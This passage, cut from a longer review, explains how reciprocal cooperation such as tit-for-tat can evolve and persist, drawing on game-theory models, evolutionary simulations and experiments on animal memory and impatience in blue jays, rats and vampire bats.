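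Mistakes do much less damage in short partnerships. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-round match has an 82% chance of passing without a mistake. An animal can also avoid some disputes if it can tell why its partner did not help, as pied flycatchers apparently can.

### More forgiving rules

Generous tit-for-tat solves the problem by sometimes forgiving a defection. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. A higher q ends disputes sooner, but if q is too high, partners can exploit the strategy.

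To find the limit, consider a partner that defects once. It saves c now. In the next round, it loses b with probability 1 − q, since that is the chance that the generous player retaliates. In a partnership with no foreseeable end (w close to 1), defecting doesn't pay as long as

(1 − q)b > c, which rearranges to q < 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive just under two thirds of defections. If the partnership may end sooner, the limit is 1 − c/(wb), or 63% at w = 0.9. Brembs gives the formula for other versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In Axelrod's version (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the forgiveness level is one third.

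Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, depends on the player's own last move as well as its partner's. The player repeats its move after receiving one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and changes it after receiving P or S. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it gets T and defects again, while its partner gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. Against an unconditional cooperator, a player that defects by mistake goes on defecting because it keeps getting T. This stops unconditional cooperators from building up.

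Both rules are much worse than tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors. The table shows what each earns over a partnership without mistakes, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. The generous player here forgives 60% of defections.

| Rule | Earns with its own kind | Earns with a defector | Defector earns with it | Share needed to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 | 3 | 5.6% |
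| Win-stay, lose-shift | 20 | −5.3 | 15.8 | 56% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 20 | −6.4 | 19.2 | 89% |

This explains a result that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992. According to Brembs, their simulation started with 100 strategies in equal numbers, 99 of them random and one close to tit-for-tat. Strategies close to always-defect spread first, by exploiting those that forgave too easily. When few victims were left, the near-copy of tit-for-tat displaced the defectors, and then a more forgiving strategy replaced it. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that tit-for-tat "needs to be present, initially only in a tiny amount".

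A year later, they allowed strategies to depend on both players' last moves. In more than 80% of 40 simulations, a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated by the end. Its main weakness is that it cooperates with a persistent defector every other round. Brembs notes that a version slightly less willing to cooperate after mutual defection can keep defectors out.

### Why no rule is safe for good

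Even without mistakes, unconditional cooperators can build up by chance in a population of tit-for-tat players. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a rare defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each unconditional cooperator, while the residents earn 20 from each other. Defectors can therefore invade once unconditional cooperators make up about 63% of the population. Mistakes speed up this build-up. Baek and colleagues point out that unconditional cooperators avoid the long disputes that mistakes cause between tit-for-tat players, so selection favours them until defectors arrive.

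Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that this kind of weakness is universal. A pure strategy is one that leaves nothing to chance. The argument has three steps:

1. When a pure strategy S plays itself, the match always follows the same sequence of moves, so S never uses its instructions for other situations.
2. One mutant can play the same sequence with S but have different instructions for those other situations. It earns as much as S does, both with S and with its own kind.
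3. A second mutant can make an unexpected move that brings those instructions into use, and then treat the first mutant better than it treats S.

If recurring mutation keeps a few of the second mutants around, the first mutant does better than S and replaces it.

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, can replace tit-for-tat in this way if mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players. The two rules always cooperate with each other, but they fare differently against a suspicious player. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection, the suspicious player copies its cooperation, and both cooperate from then on. Tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two players then take turns defecting. At w = 0.9, tit-for-two-tats earns 17 from a suspicious player and tit-for-tat earns 8.9.

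In the donation game, the proof applies whenever w > c/b, which is also the condition for tit-for-tat to keep out always-defect. Every pure strategy is then vulnerable to some mixture of mutants, including always-defect itself, as the route through suspicious tit-for-tat shows. Cooperation need not collapse, since one cooperative strategy may give way to another. The proof also assumes that players never make mistakes. In a follow-up, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be stable if mistakes are always possible and the strategy is its own best response after every possible sequence of moves. Always-defect and a modified version of tit-for-tat both meet these conditions. Mistakes make stability possible because they occasionally bring all of a strategy's instructions into use, so selection can act on them.

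Defectors that move on after cheating are another threat. Brembs describes a 1993 model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in which a defector leaves as soon as its partner stops cooperating. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat can resist such defectors if finding a new partner takes very long and partnerships last more than 1.5 rounds on average, which is the same as w > c/b. If the search takes one round, the average must exceed three rounds. If it takes half a round or less, tit-for-tat cannot resist them however long partnerships last.

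### Simulated evolution from defection

Researchers simulate mutation and selection over many generations to see how often these routes lead to cooperation. García and van Veelen started with a population of only defectors. Each player's strategy was a small set of internal states, with a move for each state and rules for which state came next. Mutation could add or remove a state, or change a move or a rule, so in principle any such strategy could evolve. The payoffs were equivalent to those for b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff, and w was 0.75. With these values, tit-for-tat would have to make up about 17% of the population to spread among defectors by itself.

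Cooperation evolved and collapsed repeatedly. In related work, the same researchers found that in populations above 500, more than 80% of the changes from one stable state to another began with a mutant that did no better than the residents but let a second mutant spread. At 1,000 players, all of the changes began this way. Some early simulations were too short to show these collapses. In 1993, for example, David Fogel reported that cooperation emerged from defection, but he ran his simulations for at most 1,000 generations.

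These players made no mistakes, so a strategy's unused instructions could change freely. Most animals make mistakes, which would expose some of those changes to selection. The result is therefore good evidence that cooperation can evolve in a population of defectors, but weaker evidence about how long it lasts in nature.

In other simulations, players respond with some probability instead of always in the same way. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, put 1,024 players on a grid. Five "genes" set a player's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. All the chances started at 50%. In each of 500,000 steps, every player played one round with each of its eight neighbours, and about 1% of players died. Offspring of their neighbours replaced them, with higher-scoring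 neighbours more likely to reproduce. Two neighbours would therefore play about 50 rounds on average before one of them died.

With a mutation rate of 0.5% per gene, cooperation evolved. The table compares the average evolved strategy with two of the fixed rules:

| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Evolved strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 23% |
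| Only the player itself defected | 100% | 0% | 32% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% | 45% |

The evolved strategy is conditional, but it is not tit-for-tat, because it usually keeps defecting after its partner cooperates, as win-stay, lose-shift does. None of the 32 rules without randomness, including tit-for-tat, appeared among the ancestors that Iliopoulos and colleagues traced, partly because a mutation gave a gene a random value, which was very unlikely to be exactly 0 or 1.

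The team also started populations from 16 fixed rules, including always-defect, and all the populations evolved towards the same cooperative strategy. The grid probably helped, because offspring lived next to their parents and formed clusters. When offspring could appear anywhere, cooperation evolved under a narrower range of conditions. The gene for the first move was used so rarely that it changed mostly by chance, which means the first-round loss that holds back a lone tit-for-tat player hardly mattered in this simulation.

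Iliopoulos and colleagues suggest that a cell could store the outcome of an earlier encounter in its level of some protein. Random variation between cells would make responses based on that level uncertain, as they are in the model. But each simulated gene stands for a whole pathway of perhaps hundreds of real genes, so the model's mutation rates can't be compared with those of DNA.

### Does mutation help or harm cooperation?

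In the grid simulation, cooperation gave way to defection when the mutation rate reached about 2.5% per gene. Replacing players faster had a similar effect. Both changes make it harder to predict how a neighbour will behave, so responding to the last round becomes less useful.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) found that fairly high mutation rates can help cooperation in large populations. The simulations started with random strategies that responded to the last round, or in some cases the last two. Players met at random, typically played about two partners each, and then tended to copy others that had scored higher. Mutation gave a player an entirely new strategy.

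A population of 1,000 players with a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5% cooperated nearly all the time, even when c was close to b. Populations of 1,000 or 10,000 evolved high levels of cooperation with c as high as 99.7% of b. Populations of 100 often got stuck at low payoffs.

A population of defectors had to wait for several players with strategies similar to tit-for-tat to appear together, and a higher mutation rate shortened the wait. In a large cooperative population, a higher rate also maintained a variety of strategies, which slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation. When the rate was above about 5%, new strategies appeared faster than selection could remove the bad ones.

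The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A mutation rate of 0.5% for each of five genes changes about 2.5% of new players, which is within Nowak's favourable range. Very high rates harm cooperation in both studies. The studies differ at low rates, where the grid simulation still favoured cooperation. Its payoffs made cooperation easier, and its players lived next to relatives.

Most of Nowak's matches had no end. As w approaches 1, x* falls to zero, so the first-round loss disappears. With c at 99.7% of b, a real pair would have to meet more than 333 times on average for tit-for-tat to resist defectors even when it was common. A mutation rate of 1%, with each mutant drawing a new strategy from the full range, is also unlike ordinary genetic change. Nowak deliberately made extreme responses more likely, and the process worked much worse without this bias. The process may be a better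 model of animals that try out new behaviour and copy successful companions than of bacteria.

García and Traulsen (2012) found in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that plausible restrictions on mutation, which make some strategies harder to reach than others, lead to less cooperation. In the table above, for example, tit-for-tat differs from always-defect in its first move and in two of the four responses. If mutation can change only one response at a time, the intermediate strategies have to survive for tit-for-tat to evolve from always-defect. How easily tit-for-tat can evolve in a real species therefore depends on which changes the species' existing genes and behaviour allow, and the models have to make assumptions about this.

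### Matching as protection

Conditional cooperation may evolve more easily when it protects a player from exploitation. In *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, Romano, Saral and De Dreu (2025) simulated populations of 240 players of two kinds. Peaceful players get a payoff of 2 if both players cooperate, 1 whenever they defect, and 0 if they cooperate with a defector. Exploitative players get 2 if they defect against a cooperator, 1 whenever they cooperate, and 0 if both players defect.

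Within each kind, equal numbers of players started with each of five rules: always cooperate, always defect, move at random, match the partner's last move, or do the opposite of it. Players that matched their partner's last move chose their first move at random. The team ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 generations for each set of conditions, with rare mutations and mistakes.

When everyone was peaceful, unconditional cooperation did best, and it still did well when a quarter of the population was exploitative. When half or more were exploitative, peaceful players did better by matching their partners, especially in long partnerships. Ordinary tit-for-tat also succeeded in these circumstances. Exploitative players did best by doing the opposite of what their partner had done. Matching evolved less readily in a standard prisoner's dilemma than among peaceful players surrounded by exploiters.

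This is weak evidence about how tit-for-tat gets started, because matching players made up a fifth of the population from the beginning. The peaceful players also do best by making the same move as their partner, so matching protects them and they have no temptation to defect against a cooperator. Romano and colleagues fixed the proportions of the two kinds of player, whereas in nature exploitation can become more or less common.

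The result probably applies best to animals that meet repeatedly and can withdraw cooperation before they suffer much harm, such as neighbours sharing a territorial border. It is harder to apply to fighting bacteria, because the first strike can leave the victim unable to respond.

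## How much do animals remember about what a partner did?

Norway rats can remember for several days how a particular partner treated them. They seem to decide whether to help that partner mainly by what it did last time, which is all tit-for-tat requires them to remember. Animals have more difficulty with rules that require counting favours or giving something up now for a much later reward.

### The case that reciprocity is too demanding

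Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argued that reciprocity is rare in animals because it requires too many mental abilities at once. An animal has to wait for a delayed reward, resist the temptation to cheat, judge whether it got back as much as it gave, and remember what each partner owes. To remember what each of several partners owes, it must also be able to tell them apart, an ability Stevens and Hauser did not list separately.

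Their clearest figures are about impatience. Psychologists often describe how a reward loses value with delay by the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Experiments put k at 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for people. A reward ten seconds away is therefore worth 13% of its immediate value to a pigeon and 37% to a rat. A person still values a reward at 88% when it is ten months away.

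If an animal valued future help in this way, it would cooperate with a tit-for-tat player only when wb/(1 + kD) > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a pigeon would stop helping if its partner took longer than about 2.5 seconds to return the help, and a rat would stop if it took longer than 10 seconds. A person could wait about ten years. The comparison exaggerates the gap between species, because the animals were waiting for food and the people for money. Impatience also depends on the situation. Blue jays strongly prefer immediate food in the laboratory, but in autumn they store acorns.

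Animals also count imprecisely. A rat that has to press a key four times for food usually gets it right, but if it has to press 24 times, it often stops anywhere between 20 and 30. Stevens and Hauser concluded that animals can exchange exact amounts only when the numbers are small. Imprecise counting is a problem for an animal that keeps a running balance of favours, but it matters much less for tit-for-tat, which only requires knowing whether the partner cooperated.

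Stevens and Hauser cite, as a partial success, an experiment in which cotton-top tamarins could pull a tool to give food to another tamarin but got none themselves. They pulled often for partners that always pulled for them and rarely for partners that never did. But they pulled less than half the time overall, and gave less food as each game went on.

### Blue jays and the wait for food

The best evidence that impatience undermines cooperation comes from captive blue jays. *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) describes an experiment that paired each of eight jays with a stooge, another jay whose choices the researchers controlled. In each round the subject hopped to one perch to cooperate or to another to defect, and could see its partner only after choosing. The researchers used a light to direct the stooge to a perch, making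 it either always defect or play tit-for-tat.

The subject got six food pellets for defecting against a cooperator, four if both cooperated, two if both defected and none for cooperating with a defector. The birds played four rounds in quick succession and then waited nearly six minutes. In some tests the subject got its food after every round, and in others the pellets accumulated in a transparent box that opened only after the fourth round. A preliminary experiment with six jays had shown that letting the food accumulate made them more willing to wait for a larger reward.

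A bird that defects when its tit-for-tat partner is about to cooperate gets six pellets in that round instead of four. Over four rounds, though, steady cooperation brings 16 pellets and steady defection only 12. The box makes the immediate gain less important, because the bird can't eat any of the food until the end.

Before each test, the team trained the jays to cooperate in a game with no temptation to defect. It then switched to the prisoner's dilemma for about 1,000 choices. Cooperation stayed high only when the stooge played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. When the stooge always defected, cooperation fell towards zero whether or not the food accumulated. When the stooge played tit-for-tat but the food came immediately, three of the eight jays kept cooperating and the other five cooperated less and less.

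The table shows how often the jays cooperated after each outcome when the stooge played tit-for-tat:

| Last round | Tit-for-tat would cooperate | Jays, food after four rounds | Jays, food at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 100% | 76% | 69% |
| **Only the jay defected** | 100% | 64% | 38% |
| **Only the stooge defected** | 0% | 59% | 50% |
| **Both defected** | 0% | 39% | 23% |

The jays were not playing tit-for-tat themselves. With the box, they cooperated more than half the time straight after the stooge had exploited them. They could have learned that one perch brought more food in the long run without keeping track of what the other bird did. The experiment therefore shows what helps a jay keep cooperating with a reciprocator, but it doesn't show that jays reciprocate.

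Stevens and Stephens (2004) point out that jays in an earlier experiment readily cooperated when there was no temptation to cheat, so the task was not too hard for them. Other birds have done no better than jays in the prisoner's dilemma. Green, Price and Hamburger found in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon* that pigeons generally defected even against tit-for-tat, and Bautista and Martín found no cooperation among coal tits in a weakened version of the game.

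Rats did somewhat better. In *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, the rats cooperated more often than they defected against a tit-for-tat opponent, but they often took the larger reward for defecting and then went back to cooperating. When the researchers cut the reward for mutual cooperation from four pellets to two and kept the reward for defecting against a cooperator at six, mutual cooperation became rarer than mutual defection.

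### How much forgetting can tit-for-tat survive?

Even a patient animal can't copy its partner's last move if it has forgotten what the partner did. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (2011), Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues measured this forgetting in 216 people in Berlin. Each person saw the names and photographs of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, who cooperated or defected at random. Participants earned money for recalling each partner's last move.

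People misremembered what a partner had done 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. Guessing every answer would give an error rate of 50%, so people with ten or more partners did about as well as if they had guessed half their answers and known the rest. Seeing one other partner before having to recall what the first had done roughly doubled the error rate. People remembered defections no better than cooperation.

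The team then simulated populations with equal numbers of nine strategies, including always-defect, unconditional cooperation, random play and several relatives of tit-for-tat. Each player met ten partners ten times and forgot their moves at the rate measured in people. Always-defect took over in 83% of the simulations. In the rest, a strategy called grim took over, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then always defects. Only 6% of the moves in the final generation were cooperative, rising to 13% with the lower rate of forgetting from the five-partner groups.

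This seems to leave little room for tit-for-tat, but a simple calculation is more encouraging. Suppose that a tit-for-tat player misremembers its partner's last move with probability e. If the partner cooperates, the player cooperates next time with probability 1 − e, and if the partner defects, with probability e. Cooperating therefore raises the chance of getting help in return by 1 − 2e, and tit-for-tat can keep out always-defect if

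w(1 − 2e)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, this holds as long as e is below 31%, which is higher than any of the average error rates in the experiment. The payoffs over a whole partnership are:

| Memory errors | Tit-for-tat with its own kind | Always-defect with tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperator with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 9.5%, as with five partners | 13.7 | 5.6 | 17.4 |
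| 24%, as with fifteen partners | 11.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A rare defector still does worse than forgetful tit-for-tat players do with each other. But forgetting, like other mistakes, lets unconditional cooperators spread (last column), and defectors can then exploit them. In the simulations, defectors had unconditional cooperators and random players to exploit from the start.

Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which strategies they included. Their mathematical analysis suggested that contrite tit-for-tat, a variant in which a player who defects by mistake accepts retaliation instead of striking back, could be evolutionarily stable with error rates of up to 17%. Forgetting at human rates makes tit-for-tat less beneficial and harder to maintain, but it does not rule out every conditional strategy.

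People also adapt when they can't remember much. In a 1998 experiment by Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind, some players had to play a memory game between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They switched to a simpler rule similar to generous tit-for-tat, and the overall outcomes were much the same. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, people tended to remember whichever kind of partner was rare. If a group has only one cheat, a player who remembers the cheat can treat everyone else as a cooperator.

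Forgetting doesn't always make people defect. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* found that people's memory of a partner's choice had almost disappeared after about ten trials. In larger groups, people reciprocated less but cooperated more, and a model with forgetting explained both changes. Some memory still seems to matter. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* controlled how many past moves players could see, and found that cooperation rose sharply when they had a minimal memory instead of none and was highest with a memory of two rounds.

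### Keeping track without counting

Schweinfurth and Call object that arguments like Stevens and Hauser's apply mainly to "calculated" reciprocity, in which an animal remembers how much help it gave and received and works out the balance. The only convincing case they know of in animals is one pair of orang-utans, and they note that people seldom keep such a tally with friends. An animal can also reciprocate in two simpler ways.

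An animal can reciprocate by forming an attitude towards a partner from their latest encounter. It only has to associate that partner with something good or bad, without remembering how much food it got or when, and each new encounter replaces the old association. An animal can also form an emotional bond with a partner, a general feeling that may explain long-term exchanges among primates. The animal can forget the separate favours because the strength of the bond sums them up. Some researchers call this emotional bookkeeping.

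Suppose a partner helps on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then refuses on Thursday. An animal that acts on its latest attitude will be unhelpful on Friday. One that relies on a bond will probably still help, because a single refusal hardly changes how it feels. A calculating animal will compare the three favours it received with what it has given back.

Many animals can easily form simple associations. Schweinfurth and Call cite experiments in which pigeons memorised 800 to 1,200 associations and baboons at least 3,500 after long training. Ravens could still tell former companions from other ravens after three years apart. An animal's attitude toward a partner can also reflect the value of the partner's help. Rats were more likely to give oat flakes to a partner that had given them banana, which they love, than to one that had given them carrot.

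The evidence for emotional bonds is less direct. Schweinfurth and Call attribute reciprocity in vampire bats to bonds partly because the other mechanisms fit badly: the bats don't match amounts, and their latest encounter predicts little. They also point out that the bats' food sharing follows their social bonds, and that the amount of food and grooming they give is linked to oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. But researchers often judge how close two animals are by how much they groom and feed each other. Unless they measure the bond in some other way, it doesn't independently explain the help.

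### Do rats add up the past?

Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2020), in *Rats play tit-for-tat instead of integrating social experience over multiple interactions*, tested whether rats judge a partner by the last encounter or by its overall record. Some partners provided food on the first three days but not on the fourth, and others provided it only on the fourth. A rat that added up favours would prefer the first kind of partner, while a rat playing tit-for-tat would prefer the second.

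The rats responded to a partner based on their most recent encounter with it. Forgetting doesn't explain this, since in a separate test they responded just as strongly to an encounter from three days before. According to the University of St Andrews' *I'll scratch yours if you scratch mine*, this was the first study in which animals had conflicting experiences of the same partner, so nobody yet knows how common this rule is.

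A memory that fades quickly could produce the same preference. If each encounter counts half as much as the next one, three helpful days followed by a refusal score ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 0.875, while three refusals followed by a helpful day score 1. The rats' preference therefore rules out two possibilities: that they simply add up all past help, and that their memory fades steadily but so slowly that each encounter counts more than about 54% as much as the next. A rat whose memory fades faster than that would behave very much like a tit-for-tat player.

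Wild rats may live in colonies of more than 150, so they also need to tell partners apart. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021) paired each of 24 female rats with a new partner on each of four successive days. In one treatment, the first three partners provided food and the fourth did not. In the other, only the fourth did. On the fifth day, the rat could provide food for one of the four.

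Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more to the partner that had helped them than to the one that had not. They typically first pulled after 7 seconds for a helper and 107 seconds for a non-helper. Their response did not detectably depend on whether they had met that partner one day or four days earlier, or on whether their most recent partner had been helpful. So the rats were responding to a particular individual, even after meeting others in between.

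One weakness is that Kettler and colleagues chose the rats that had pulled most often in training as helpers and those that had pulled least as non-helpers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how lively they were at the wire mesh, and the test rats might have responded to those differences.

The rats also gave more to helpers that had given them more, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that rats remember more than whether a partner was helpful, but it conflicts with earlier studies in which they did not match amounts. The rats need not have counted, because receiving more food could simply create a more positive attitude. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, rats cooperated more with partners that had freed them from a tube, but not with partners with which they had made more coordinated pulls. However, they had spent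 different amounts of time with the helpful and unhelpful partners, which might have affected the result.

### Helping strangers after receiving help

In generalised reciprocity, an animal only has to remember whether its recent encounters went well and doesn't need to recognise its partners. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, gave 19 female rats five daily sessions with three unfamiliar partners that pulled a stick to bring them food. In the comparison, three other unfamiliar partners did not pull, and the experimenter gave the rat the same amount of food at the end of each session. On the sixth day, the rat could pull the stick to bring food to a rat it had never met.

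The rats pulled a median of 0.86 times a minute after receiving help and 0.71 times a minute after receiving none. Hunger can't easily explain the difference, because they got the same amount of food in both treatments. They were also not just repeating a habit, since they pulled only 0.29 times a minute when alone, after either treatment. But the effect is modest, and Schweinfurth and Call report that male rats do not show it.

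Rutte and Taborsky suggest that generalised reciprocity could result from a fairly simple change in hormones or brain activity, similar to the one that makes an animal more likely to win a fight after winning one. The disadvantage of such a simple rule is that defectors benefit too. In models, generalised reciprocity can maintain cooperation in small groups, where help given to anyone has a fair chance of being returned.

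Rats seem to use this rule mainly when they know nothing about a partner. When they know something about the partner, they use that information, as in the experiment with four partners. Rutte and Taborsky call this the hierarchical information hypothesis.

### Repaying help and helping in order to be repaid

Rats have repaid partners up to six days after receiving help, although the calculation about impatience implied that a rat should not help if the return takes more than ten seconds. That calculation is based on an animal that helps in order to get something back. A rat that repays a favour may only be responding to help it has already received, in which case a delay before its own reward would not matter.

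*The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrospective reciprocity, repaying past help, from prospective reciprocity, helping so that the other will help later. Citing earlier research, it reports that many species repay help but that researchers have documented the prospective kind only in humans. Children start to repay help at about two or three, but to help strategically only at around five, as they get better at thinking ahead and waiting for rewards.

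People cooperate more when they expect to interact again. Keupp and colleagues treat whether other species do this as an open question. The jays do not settle it, because they could have learned to cooperate from past rewards. To find out, researchers could vary whether an animal will meet the same partner again, keep their history the same, and see whether the animal helps more when another meeting is likely. The animal would need some way of recognising that another meeting was coming.

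An animal that responds only to what a partner has already done can repay a favour but has no reason to do the first one, whereas tit-for-tat begins by cooperating. Natural selection can favour doing that first favour even if the animal has no foresight. If animals that were a little helpful to new partners left more offspring because some of those partners repaid them, that readiness to help could spread. The condition wb > c concerns the average effect on reproduction, so an animal can meet it without estimating the chance of meeting a partner again (w).

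### Which limits apply to which rules

The demands differ so much that no single mental ability limits all forms of reciprocity:

| Rule | What the animal has to remember | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to a partner in contact | Nothing about past encounters | The two must stay together |
| Generalised reciprocity | How recent encounters with anyone went | Help also goes to defectors |
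| Tit-for-tat | Who the partner is and what it did last | Confusing partners or forgetting their last move |
| Emotional bond | Who the partner is and a general feeling about it | Slow to respond when a good partner starts cheating |
| Calculated reciprocity | Who gave what, and how much | Counting, and memory for many separate events |
| Helping in order to be repaid | Enough to judge whether the partner is likely to repay | Impatience and planning |

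Stevens and Hauser's argument is most convincing for the last two rules and weaker for tit-for-tat, where the main difficulty is keeping track of many partners whose behaviour keeps changing. An animal that regularly deals with only a few partners largely avoids this problem, and so do organisms that rely on contact or a fixed meeting place instead of recognition. Limited memory is therefore unlikely to be the main reason researchers have found so few clear cases of tit-for-tat.

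## Does natural selection favour simple rules over complex ones?

Natural selection favours simple rules in some circumstances, but this does not fully explain why researchers have found so few complex ones. Complex rules can win in simulations, although simulations also give some support to the idea that evolution cannot produce them. Biologists have probably failed to detect complex rules in many species, because few experiments could have told them from simple ones.

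### How many rules there are

A deterministic rule has one fixed response, cooperate or defect, to every history it distinguishes. One round has four possible outcomes, so a rule that uses only the last round (a memory-1 rule) needs four responses. Leaving aside the first move, there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, show how fast the number grows:

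| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The huge number of possible complex rules is a weaker reason to expect simple ones than it seems, because evolution does not have to try every rule. A population that tried a million new memory-3 rules every second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all. But mutation changes rules that already exist, and at most 16 changes separate any two memory-2 rules.

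Some complicated rules are also closer to always-defect than some simpler rules are. Hilbe and colleagues describe an "all-or-none" rule that cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last two rounds. With one response for each of the 16 possible two-round histories, this rule differs from always-defect in only four responses. Tit-for-tat differs in eight, because it cooperates whenever the partner's last move was cooperation. The number of possible rules is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reach a particular one.

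### Instructions that hardly ever matter

Selection can act on an instruction only if organisms use it. When the chance of another round is w = 0.9, a partnership reaches round 100 with probability 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 times in 100,000. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation earns a player 2 per round, or an average of 20 over the whole partnership. A faulty instruction might make the player lose 2 in one particular round.

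As a rough guide, selection outweighs chance if the expected loss, as a share of fitness, is greater than 1/N, where N is the size of the population. If payoffs translate directly into offspring, the results are:

| Round with the faulty instruction | Chance of reaching it | Population needed for selection to outweigh chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 11 |
| 10 | 39% | 26 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 1,700 |
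| 100 | 0.003% | 340,000 |
| 200 | 0.00000008% | 13 billion |

In a population of a few thousand birds, an instruction for round 100 would change mostly by chance. Selection could still maintain it in a very large population of bacteria. Most organisms' fitness depends on much more than one kind of partnership, so the population needed to maintain the instruction would be larger in practice.

This is a good argument against rules that follow a long timetable, but a weaker one against rules that respond to recent events, because the same events can happen early or late in a partnership. Even so, some of a memory-2 rule's instructions seldom apply. When two all-or-none players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect for the next two rounds and then return to cooperation. Between them, they encounter seven of the 16 possible histories. The other nine arise only if a player makes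 another mistake.

Hilbe and colleagues saw signs of this weaker selection in their simulations, where the memory-1 rules that evolved were closer to the ideal all-or-none pattern than the memory-2 rules were. The team also checked all 65,536 memory-2 rules and found four versions of the two-round all-or-none rule that differed only in their responses to very unusual histories. Those responses can change by chance with almost no effect on how the players behave.

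### Defecting in the last round

If two tit-for-tat players meet exactly ten times, with b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 20. A mutant that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 21. Once this mutant is common, another that defects in the last two rounds does better than it, and so on. The online discussion *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* asks why evolution has not destroyed cooperation in this way, given that every real partnership ends eventually.

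One reply is that a maximum length hardly matters if partnerships almost never reach it. If a partnership has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, up to a maximum of 10,000 rounds, a player that defects only in round 10,000 has less than a 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ chance of ever behaving differently from tit-for-tat. Selection could not favour such a player in any real population.

The article's counterexample is a rule that plays tit-for-tat for 150 rounds and then always defects. Among tit-for-tat players, it loses only about one ten-millionth of its fitness, so it could become common by chance. Selection would then favour mutants that start defecting in round 150, then in round 149, and so on.

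This is possible in principle, but the weak selection that lets the rule spread also slows the countdown. Defecting one round earlier gains c, but only in the rare partnerships that last that long. In a population of 1,000, chance would have to bring the start of defection down to about round 38 before selection took over. Tit-for-tat could also return. After the others start defecting, the rest of the match is the same as a new match between tit-for-tat and always-defect, so tit-for-tat needs the same 5.6% share as before to spread at w = 0.9.

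Even when the number of rounds is fixed, defection need not spread back from the last round to the first. In the ten-round game, suppose most players defect in the last n rounds. Ordinary tit-for-tat does better than they do once its share of the population is above 1/(2n − 2). This threshold is 50% when n = 2 and only 12.5% when n = 5, but when n = 1 tit-for-tat can never invade. A few relatives living close together could reach the required share locally. One participant in the discussion suggests that cooperation could then rise and fall in cycles.

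The countdown also requires an organism to detect that the end is near. By the rule wb > c, it gains by defecting only when the chance of another meeting falls below c/b, or one third in this example. An animal that normally has a 90% chance of meeting its partner again would need a fairly reliable sign that the partnership was ending, because defecting on a false alarm would lose it the partner's help.

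Some organisms respond to signs that a partnership may soon end. Phage lambda, for example, leaves its host when the host is damaged. Researchers could test whether vampire bats use age as such a sign by checking whether old bats stop sharing food, or whether others stop sharing with them. If bats that are likely to die soon remain just as helpful, they may be unable to use age as a sign, or they may benefit from helping in some other way, such as by feeding relatives.

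### The cost of extra machinery

To follow a rule that depends on past events, an organism needs some way to record those events and respond to them. If this machinery uses energy or slows reproduction, a simpler organism that behaves the same way will leave more offspring. Selection would then work against complex rules, but also against tit-for-tat, which depends on the partner's last move.

In 1986, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how a preference for simple rules can undermine tit-for-tat. He modelled strategies as machines with internal states, and assumed that players prefer the machine with fewer states if two machines earn the same. Tit-for-tat needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting, but it never enters the defecting state when it plays a copy of itself without mistakes. A player can therefore remove that state and earn just as much by cooperating unconditionally.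 Once enough players have done this, defectors can exploit them.

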